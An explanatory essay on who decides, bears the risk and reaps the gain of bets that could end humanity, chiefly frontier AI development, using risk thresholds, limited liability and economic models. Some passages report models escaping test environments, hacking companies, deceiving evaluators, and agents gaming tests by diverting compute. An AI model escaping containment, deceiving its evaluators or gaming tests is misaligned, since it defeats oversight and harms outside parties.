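# Who should bear the risks and receive the rewards of bets that could end humanity: private and public control of catastrophic decisions, and the case of competing AI developers

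## What an existential-scale bet is and who decides on one today

An existential-scale bet is a decision that could bring a large gain but carries a real chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A bet's catastrophe probability, written p, is the chance that it ends in one of these ways. The main candidate for such a bet today is the development of ever more capable artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, are competing to build the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Some of their leaders have said publicly that the result could be catastrophic.

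A bet in this sense requires someone to decide on it, so an asteroid strike does not count. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild, change the rules and punish whoever was at fault. Loss of control counts as existential, along with extinction, because people might survive with no way to reverse it.

The possible gain is as much a part of the definition of an existential-scale bet as the danger. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe both for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human mental abilities. They assume for the sake of analysis that it will arrive, without trying to prove this likely. Such machines could replace almost all human labour, including research, and could plausibly multiply economic growth rates many times over. Medicine might advance until ageing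 no longer limited lifespan. The machines would also bring a risk of destruction, up to and including extinction, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think would plausibly not be very small.

### Four roles

Saying that a company "is taking a risk" can refer to four roles: deciding to go ahead with a project, owning it, bearing the loss if it fails, and receiving the gain if it succeeds. A man who bets his own savings on a horse fills all four roles himself, so the rest of the world has little reason to interfere.

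With a frontier model, the roles are split among different groups. Managers and directors make the decisions, and shareholders own the company. In the worst case, everyone alive bears the loss, and so do all the people who would otherwise have been born later. The gains are spread unevenly. Shareholders and employees with shares take the profit, customers get a useful product, and people with no connection to the company may one day get a cheaper medicine or lose a job.

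Experts on AI risk similarly distinguish between those in danger and those who ought to act. In late 2025, 272 of them rated 24 risks, most of them much smaller than extinction, for the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged users of AI and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

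### How a chemical plant keeps the roles in line

Separate roles have long been common in industry. A chemical plant is one example. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A company wants to build a facility beside a town. Each year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a tank will burst and release a gas that kills 100 townspeople, an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. A risk externality is the part of a risk that falls on people other than the one who takes it.

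Comparing this risk with the cost of a stronger tank requires putting a price on the risk. The usual price is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money per expected death avoided that people's choices about small risks imply. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them will die from the added risk. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, and American regulators use figures of roughly that size. The figure describes small risks spread over many people. It becomes unreliable as the risk to each person grows, and it does not imply that any of these workers would accept certain death for $10 million.

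At that price the plant's risk costs the town $1 million a year. Several institutions push this cost back towards the company:

- Property gives the company some reason for care, because an explosion would destroy its own buildings.
- Contract lets the workers demand higher pay for dangerous work, or go elsewhere. The townspeople have no contract.
- Damages make the company pay for the deaths it causes. Say a stronger tank costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk, which saves the town $500,000. A company that never pays damages will not buy the tank. One that pays in full will.

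Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, weakens the last of these. If the company is worth $200 million and the gas release would do $1 billion of harm, the victims go without the other $800 million. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay its full damages judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Its expected bill for damages falls to $200,000 a year. The stronger tank would save it only $100,000 of that, so it does not buy the tank.

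Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the company must insure the full $1 billion, an insurer with records from similar plants will charge about $1 million a year plus its margin, and about half as much once the company installs the stronger tank, so the tank pays for itself again. Where insurance fails, a regulator can order the tank or refuse the permit. These institutions are imperfect, but together they shift much of the loss back to the people who decide.

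### Where the arrangement breaks

Courts, insurance and individual choice can't manage existential-scale bets as they do ordinary industrial risks, because the danger reaches everyone. When a tank bursts at a plant, most of the world is untouched, so a judge in another city can hear the case and an insurer can pay claims from the premiums of plants that did not explode. After extinction, no one would be left to judge the case or share the loss. People also can't avoid the risk beforehand, as they might with a plant by moving upwind or turning down a job there.

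Managers and shareholders would also die in such a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful that the distant owner of a chemical plant lacks. But a decision-maker who counts only his own life and his family's ignores billions of other lives, so the p he would accept can be well above the p that would suit everybody.

Another difficulty is that damages deter a company only if it expects to pay them later. After extinction there would be no claimant, court or defendant, so the expected payment for the worst outcome is zero under any law. If people survived but had lost control, a court might still sit, but it could not enforce its judgment. A rule can therefore affect the decision only if it applies before the bet, for example as a permit or a charge on the risk itself.

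The odds are also unknown. The insurer in the example could set a premium because tanks have burst before. No one can work out a rate for human extinction that way, because there is no record of past cases and there never will be. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

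Critics dismiss such figures altogether for this reason. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and that a claim that isn't resembles a religious one. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts one route to extinction, an engineered virus, because making one depends on temperature, sequence and order of assembly, and a single error ruins the virus.

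Khlaaf is right that nobody can check a headline figure of 10%, but nobody can check a figure of zero either, and a company that goes ahead is acting on some view of the odds whether or not it states one. Xing's objection is more useful because it concerns a step that people can investigate, and they can investigate other steps too. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of frontier models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies, and of models that tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations. Such incidents are evidence about parts of the path to catastrophe, but how those parts combine into p remains a matter of judgement.

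A smaller AI disaster would be terrible, but unlike an existential one it would leave survivors, courts and a record, so the institutions around the chemical plant could still do some of their work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert surveyed gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

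### Who decides on a frontier model

Developing a frontier model involves at least two decisions. A company's managers first commit the computing power and money to train it, and after testing they decide whether to release it. Both decisions are now mostly under private control, meaning that the company's owners, directors or managers make them. Under public control, a state or an international body would make them, through ownership or the power to forbid.

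In the spring of 2025, almost every developer had an internal safety policy, and most had made voluntary commitments to the US government, such as letting third parties evaluate their models. Pillay (2025) pointed out in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that none of this had the force of law. This has changed somewhat since, with new European powers over such models from August 2026. The United States has no mandate for the whole industry. TVW reports that President Trump has moved to limit regulation by individual states and has chosen a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

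Screening an AI model before release comes too late to prevent accidents that happen while the model is still inside the company. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Governments can still step in abruptly. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two already released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before that order, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

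Some of the people who hold this power say they have too much of it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that those leading the technology carry "a huge amount of responsibility—probably too much". Pillay notes that Hassabis has called for new international institutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN in September 2026 that he was uneasy about so few private companies controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

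Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers talk of an AI takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is centralized control of AI, because AI will filter so much of what people read and hear. On that view, giving the decision to a single public authority could make matters worse.

### What company heads and researchers say about the odds

In February 2025, Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, Pillay reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, he, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. Other executives talk about the potential rewards. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in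 Paris in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

Amodei used to speak of such percentages but now objects to them. In the CNN interview, which DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* quotes, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He argued that a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice, when the danger depends on the path taken and is very low on the right path but could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. He thinks the right path requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together.

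This is a sensible way to break the problem down, but it still requires estimating a single overall probability, p. Suppose the danger is 1% on the good path and 30% on the bad one. Then p is 15.5% if the two paths are equally likely, and 3.9% if the good path has a 90% chance. Anyone who decides to proceed still has to judge which path the world is on, and by Amodei's account no single company can settle that.

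Employees have been blunter. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned on September 9, 2026 with a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives"; NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reproduces the post. Coxon also says that executives voice more fear in private than in the press. Sceptics suspect that large companies instead exaggerate the danger in public to obtain rules that burden their smaller rivals. Outsiders cannot verify either account of their motives.

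These statements are all judgements, as are researchers' answers to surveys. The best-known survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asks published AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is nearly the same as the bad outcome of an existential-scale bet. The latest round was run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

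Individual estimates vary widely around these averages. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in the previous round, in 2023, the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also found wide disagreement when it asked 50 researchers and experts about the period before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and still others thought too little is known for any estimate, according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

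The AI Impacts sample has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These figures include disasters that humanity would survive and exclude a loss of control that kills no one, so they are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. Both sets of figures also cover AI as a whole. A company about to train one model needs the chance that this model causes the catastrophe, which neither group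 of experts estimated. That chance can be no higher than the total and may be far lower.

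## The gap between what a company risks and what everyone risks

A company that knew the chance of its next model causing a catastrophe would still have to decide how high a chance is too high. Its answer can differ from the right one for everybody else, because it keeps only part of the gain and suffers only part of the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes how companies may have too little reason to spend on safety when the harm falls on third parties, or is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Simple algebra shows how much the two answers can differ, and that the company's is sometimes the more cautious one.

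### Two thresholds

Suppose a company is considering a project that succeeds with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p. If it succeeds, it is worth W to society as a whole, and the company captures a share s of that. If it fails, society loses L and the company loses E, which may be much less. If the company doesn't go ahead, nobody gains or loses anything. Assume that the company and society both care only about the average result, and ignore rivals for now.

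The company's average gain is (1 − p) × sW, and its average loss is p × E. The gain is larger when

p < sW / (sW + E).

Society counts the whole gain and the whole loss, so the project is worth doing when

p < W / (W + L).

These are the private threshold and the social threshold. If the private one is higher, there is a range of p in which the company goes ahead although society loses on average. To see when this happens, write sW / (sW + E) > W / (W + L) and multiply out. That gives sW² + sWL > sW² + WE. The first term on each side cancels, and dividing by W leaves

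sL > E.

The left side, sL, is the loss the company would suffer if it took the same share of the loss as it takes of the gain. If its actual loss E is smaller than that, the company is too bold. If E equals sL, the thresholds coincide, whether the company's share is 2% or 60%. The size of the prize affects how high the thresholds are, but not which is higher.

This example uses illustrative figures for a bet that could end humanity. Success would be worth $1,000 trillion to humanity, and the company would keep 2% of that, or $20 trillion. If the bet failed, the company would lose everything it has, say $1 trillion, while humanity would lose 8 billion lives, worth $12,000 trillion at $1.5 million each. That value per life is well below the American figure of about $10 million because most of the world is much poorer, and the total leaves out everyone not yet born.

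The private threshold is then 20 / 21, or about 95%, and the social threshold is 1,000 / 13,000, or about 7.7%. If p is 20%, the company's expected gain is $15.8 trillion, while humanity's expected loss is $1,600 trillion. For the two thresholds to match, the company would have to stand to lose 2% of $12,000 trillion, or $240 trillion, which is roughly what the world produces in two years.

### When the company is too cautious

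The same formula gives the opposite result for many ordinary projects. Suppose a new product would be worth $1 trillion to society and its worst failure would do $100 billion of damage, which the company must pay in full. E and L are then both $100 billion, and with a 2% share, sL is $2 billion, far less than E. Because the company bears the whole loss but keeps only 2% of the gain, it accepts a p of up to about 17%, while society would benefit on average from any p up to about 91%. If p were 50%, society would gain $450 billion on average but the company would lose $40 billion, so the company would turn the project down.

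This is one way to understand the case for limited liability. If the law capped the company's loss at $2 billion, its threshold would rise to 91% and match society's. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes the conventional view that limited liability encourages companies to take excessive risks, which society accepts so that they can raise capital efficiently. The cap helps in the $100 billion case, but in the existential case E is already far too small, and a cap can only make it smaller.

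A developer can therefore take too little risk in one decision and too much in another. It might hold back a useful medical product for fear of lawsuits, yet start training a model that could end humanity.

A company that is visibly cautious may still not be cautious enough. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) analyses firms that deploy capable AI under the threat of security breaches. Such a firm may deploy less AI than it would without that threat, but still more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the damage from a breach.

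Both errors also appear in a model from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), by a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements writing in his own name. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for things the owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each owner accounts for that loss but treats its probability as fixed. Under the paper's conditions, the firms together then invest too much in AI, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

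Adding a second industry can reverse this. In a numerical example that Pinter constructed, one industry makes software and the other makes devices. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, so software prices rise. The software firms' agents care partly about profit, so they put more capacity into useful work, and less goes astray across the economy. This means the device industry had been investing too little in AI. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other. The example is a reason to doubt that private firms always build too much AI, but it is a weak guide to bets that nobody survives, because the economy in Pinter's model survives the common loss.

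### How much of the gain an innovator keeps

The 2% share in these examples is close to an estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He calculated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The estimate covers American business outside farming from the end of the Second World War to about 2001, and counts only profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking. In Nordhaus's calculation, innovators keep 7% of the value in the first year. This profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. About half of it is gone after three years, while customers continue to benefit from lower prices.

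Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the calculation to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction. ("Schumpeterian" profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns by innovating.)

An average across half a century of American business is weak evidence about frontier AI. The share of gains that companies keep varies a great deal by industry. Drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the value they create, whereas weather forecasters keep very little of the value of better forecasts. Investors have overestimated this share before. Nordhaus calculated that the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of American technology firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. Using his own estimate of the share, the gains they could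 keep were worth about $400 billion. An AI developer might keep a similarly small share if rivals soon match its models, but it would keep far more if it established a lasting monopoly.

The exact share matters little for a bet that could end humanity. In the table, W stays at $1,000 trillion and L at $12,000 trillion, and only the company's gain or loss changes.

| Illustrative case | Share kept (s) | Company's loss (E) | Private threshold | Social threshold |
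|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2% | $1 trillion | 95% | 7.7% |
| Rivals copy almost everything | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 50% | 7.7% |
| Lasting monopoly | 20% | $1 trillion | 99.5% | 7.7% |
| Owners count $100 trillion of their other wealth | 2% | $100 trillion | 17% | 7.7% |

If the company stood to lose $1 trillion, it would take too much risk unless it kept less than 0.01% of the gain. The measure in the last row narrows the gap more, because it increases what the decision-makers stand to lose.

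A commentary published by Project Syndicate (2024) made a common complaint about AI companies, that the returns from AI will stay private while the public bears any future costs. If Nordhaus's estimate holds for AI, the claim about returns is wrong, because nearly all the value of an innovation usually goes to people other than the innovator. But the worry about costs remains, because a company can have a strong financial incentive to take a bet that is terrible for everyone else even if 98% of the gain would go to others.

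### Company heads would die too

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist and self-described admirer of markets, describes the danger as an external cost that markets do not correct. One reader replied that this may explain why an ordinary employee stays, since someone else would take the job if he quit. But a chief executive controls the company's spending. If he values his own survival and thinks the danger is real and near, why would he keep paying for more powerful systems?

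To test the objection, put a single person in place of the company. Let g be what success is worth to him and v the value he places on the rest of his life, in the same units. He is willing to go ahead when

p < g / (g + v).

In the main example, an average person would gain an equal share of the $1,000 trillion, which is $125,000, and would risk a life worth $1.5 million. The threshold for that person is 125,000 / 1,625,000, or 7.7%, the same as for society. Someone with average stakes could ignore the other 8 billion people and still choose the p that suits them on average, because his gains and losses are in the same proportion as theirs.

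The head of a developer may gain more than the average person, including a fortune, enormous power and a place in history. If success is worth half as much to him as the rest of his life, he accepts a risk p of up to 33%, more than four times the social threshold. Someone with nothing to gain should accept no risk. Everyone faces the same danger, but their interests match only if they also share the gains in proportion to what each has to lose.

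The objection is partly right, because fear of death lowers the acceptable risk from 95% to 33% in this example. It could even lower it below 7.7%. A man who already has several billion dollars may get little pleasure from several more, and if he cares nothing for power or fame, his g could be less than a twelfth of his v. He would then be more careful than society needs him to be. But this depends on the character and ambitions of a handful of people, which outsiders can't observe very well.

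Besides money and fame, g can include a longer life. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if superintelligence overcame ageing, people who care a lot about their own long-term survival could want it to arrive soon enough to save them. A man of 75 might expect to live another ten years, and gain thirty more if the technology came in time. If only years of life count, he should accept a p of up to 75%. His granddaughter, with seventy years ahead of her and the same thirty to gain, should accept no more than 30%, and she also has time to wait. Bostrom and colleagues add that someone who cares little about distant years might prefer to postpone superintelligence until he is close to death, because its arrival could bring a period of heightened danger.

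*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all human mental work, and reaches the same conclusion about exposure. Each player in the model fully accounts for its own losses from a catastrophe, yet both still deploy earlier than is best for society. In a catastrophe, each player loses an amount D and society loses 2D, but whoever deploys first gets nearly all of the prize.

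A simpler version without the race shows why. Suppose the prize is also worth D. A player who would receive all of it accepts a p of up to 50%. The two players together would gain D but risk 2D, so their limit is D / (D + 2D), or one third. If they agreed to split the prize equally, each would gain half of D and still risk D, so each would also stop at one third. The gap is far wider when 8 billion people bear the risk and only a few of them receive the prize.

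### Why owners may gain from wider odds

Limited liability can also make owners prefer a more extreme bet to a milder one. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic, 2018) gives the example of an investor who keeps all of the gain from an investment with a 90% chance of making $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $900 million. The average result is zero, so if the investor has $900 million and must cover any loss himself, he has no reason to go ahead.

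If everything is five times bigger, the investment either makes $500 million or loses $4.5 billion. Society's average gain is still zero. But the investor can lose no more than his $900 million, so his average gain is now $360 million. If he sets up a limited company that needs only $100 million of capital, his average gain rises to $440 million. Simkovic stresses that the extra $80 million comes from the people who would bear the uncovered loss and is not new wealth.

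The social threshold stays at 10% as the bet grows, because the gain and the loss grow together. The investor's threshold rises from 10% to 36%, and reaches 83% with the limited company.

The standard way to describe this in finance is as a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder profits if the thing is worth more than that price and otherwise doesn't buy it. Following earlier work by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, Miller (1977) explained in *The Wealth Transfers of Bankruptcy* that shares in an indebted company work the same way. The shareholders can keep the company by paying its debts, or leave it to the creditors if it is worth less than it owes.

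In one of Miller's examples, a company owes 1,100 due next year, when it is equally likely to be worth 1,210 or 220. Its shareholders will have either 110 or nothing. If investors require a return of 10%, the shares are worth 50 today. If the company switches to a riskier plan that is equally likely to leave it worth 1,300 or 100, it wastes money, because its total value today falls from 650 to 636. But the shareholders now have an even chance of getting 200, so their shares rise to 91, while the creditors lose 55.

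A wider range of possible outcomes doesn't always benefit a company's owners. Robert Merton concluded in 1973 that more risk in a stock never lowers the value of an option on it, but *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* (*Journal of Financial Economics*) gives a counterexample and derives a condition under which one option is worth more than another. A riskier plan may also reduce the likely profit so much that even the owners are worse off.

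Creditors know about the temptation and, as Miller notes, charge more interest or write loan terms that forbid risky changes. Accident victims, like the people living beside the chemical plant, have no such contract. In Simkovic's example, a nuclear plant operator with $100 million in assets loses the same amount whether a disaster does $120 million of damage or $120 billion. Likewise, an AI developer's shareholders lose no more on their shares from human extinction than from bankruptcy, because a share can't be worth less than nothing.

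Companies can increase this protection by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets and taking the profits out as they arrive. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, says that even the largest businesses increasingly do this, and lists AI among the technologies that could make the resulting disasters bigger. He cites Simkovic's estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about 20% of American GDP, and calls it conservative. But Simkovic, in his introduction, puts the known external costs of economic activity at between 5% and 20% of GDP. Not all of those costs come from limited liability, because a factory can pollute a river under any form of ownership.

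The usual argument relies partly on investors spreading their risk, which they cannot do with extinction. Simkovic points out that an investor with small stakes in thousands of nuclear plants, each a separate limited company, should want all of them to skimp on maintenance, because the rest would more than make up for the few that failed. But a single failure that caused extinction would destroy every other investment and kill the investor. Many of a developer's ultimate owners also hold only a tiny share of it through a fund, so their profit from success would be trivial compared with their lives. By the formula for a single person, they should be very cautious.

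But managers, not small shareholders, make the decision, and Simkovic argues that they don't need shareholders to tell them to take large risks if their pay and jobs depend on the share price. A manager who cannot spread his career across many companies has some reason to be careful. Paying him in shares is meant to align him with the owners, but it weakens that reason and ties him to their financial interest in the company, not their interest in staying alive.

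## How much risk would be worth taking, and for whom

The social threshold of 7.7% in the main example depended on an assumed prize of $1,000 trillion. Several researchers have tried to work out what the prize would be worth instead. They imagine a planner who decides on everyone's behalf and cares about each person equally. Let W₀ be the value of humanity's future without the bet, and W₁ its value if the bet succeeds. If failure leaves nothing of value, the planner should go ahead when

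(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀, which means p < 1 − W₀ / W₁.

This is the earlier social threshold, with W₁ − W₀ as the gain and W₀ as the loss. A bet that would double the value of the future is worth taking at a p of up to 50%, and one that would improve it by 1% is worth taking at a p of up to about 1%. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much better a richer or longer life would be than the one people already expect.

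### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He restates the question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025): if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but came with a one-time risk of killing everyone, how much risk would people accept?

How much risk is worth taking depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so a future with ten more doublings is far better than one with two. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and all future doublings together add only twice as much as the next one. Great riches would then improve life very little compared with what extinction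 would take away.

The planner also needs to value a year of life in money to weigh wealth against survival. Jones notes that the regulators' figure of $10 million per life is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. For someone with 40 years left, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption.

According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Jones's 2024 paper also has a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. To illustrate with figures that are not Jones's, suppose the AI adds 10% a year to consumption, growth stops when the AI does, and the yearly risk is 1%. One more year of AI then makes everyone permanently 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption.

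That price starts at 4.5 and rises as people get richer, because money matters less to them. If θ is 1, the price reaches ten after about 55 years, and the total chance of extinction by then is about 42%. If θ is 2, it reaches ten after about seven years, and the total chance by then is about 7%.

Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away, so they keep their value even when extra consumption adds little. Suppose again that extra consumption were worth nothing, but AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Average remaining life would double from 100 years to 200, and a p of up to 50% would be acceptable. The limit falls to 25% if the planner counts each year as worth 1% less than the year before.

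### A limit close to zero

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They argue that human decisions would slow the economy down, so explosive growth requires people to hand the key decisions over to AI, which also creates the danger. In their baseline, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and θ is 1.5, which they consider realistic. With these values, the planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

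They also consider a disaster that is certain but comes later, and find that the planner should go ahead only if extinction is at least 196 years away. This is the same answer, because at a discount rate of 3% a loss in 196 years counts for about 0.28% of the same loss today. If the yearly danger keeps rising as people consume more, the planner should never go ahead.

The limit is low largely because life is worth so much in their formula. The formula gives life no value at some minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average American consumption is $56,000 a year, the minimum is little more than a dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, roughly a hundred times the value that regulators use. The last column below repeats their calculation with the regulators' value.

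| Curvature (θ) | Highest acceptable p in Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable p if a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | about 0.001% | 10% |

Jones's point about curvature still holds, since the limit falls as θ rises in both columns. But the limit falls to a fraction of a percent only if we put an extremely high price on life or have some further reason to fear extinction. We may have such a reason, since the regulators' price is unreliable for large risks.

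### What to spend on lowering the risk

Even a planner who accepts the bet should pay to make it safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

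The right amount to spend depends on how much people are willing to pay and on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best spending averages over 8% of GDP, and most cases justify at least 1%, or about $850 per American per year. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

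Growiec and Prettner get far larger numbers. With θ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year and forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their model economy grows by 30% a year, so even the remaining eighth would overtake today's consumption within about seven years. Their planner is also buying complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. Jones's question is closer to the one a government faces. Both papers conclude that the world spends far too little on reducing the risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on catastrophic AI risks in 2020, which is less than one cent per person.

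### The surgery comparison

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on existential risk, starts from the fact that everyone alive is going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics of AI companies often do. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it he will die of the disease.

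His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

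(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − p > 2.9%, so p must be below about 97%.

This result assumes that ageing ends for everyone soon after the launch and that no other route to much longer life exists. It also assumes that a person's 1,390th year of life is worth as much as their next one, and that only people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom's p covers only extinction and excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive.

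Bostrom relaxes some of these assumptions. If success would add only 20 years, raising the average from 40 to 60, the limit drops to 33%. Discounting matters almost as much. The table applies his formulas to the same choice between now and never, with his middle values for discounting and for diminishing returns to extra life.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% |
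| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra life | 35% |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 61% |

Even 35% may be too high for most people. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Yet his middle value for diminishing returns, which he takes from studies in health economics, implies that people would accept a 40% risk of death to double their remaining lifespan. If people are more cautious than that, the limits in the table should be even lower.

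### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of a safer method. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers p by a fixed percentage each year. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the yearly fall in p outweighs those deaths. His formula gives the following waits without discounting.

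| Yearly reduction in p | Best wait if p starts at 20% | Best wait if p starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None |
| 10% of its level | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 90% of its level | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when research is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research is soon finished. Discounting by 3% a year lengthens the two waits in the middle row to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the waits, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

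In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He assumes that safety research would progress rapidly once researchers could study the finished system, and then slow down. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Tests during the pause could shorten or extend it, provided the people in charge act on the results.

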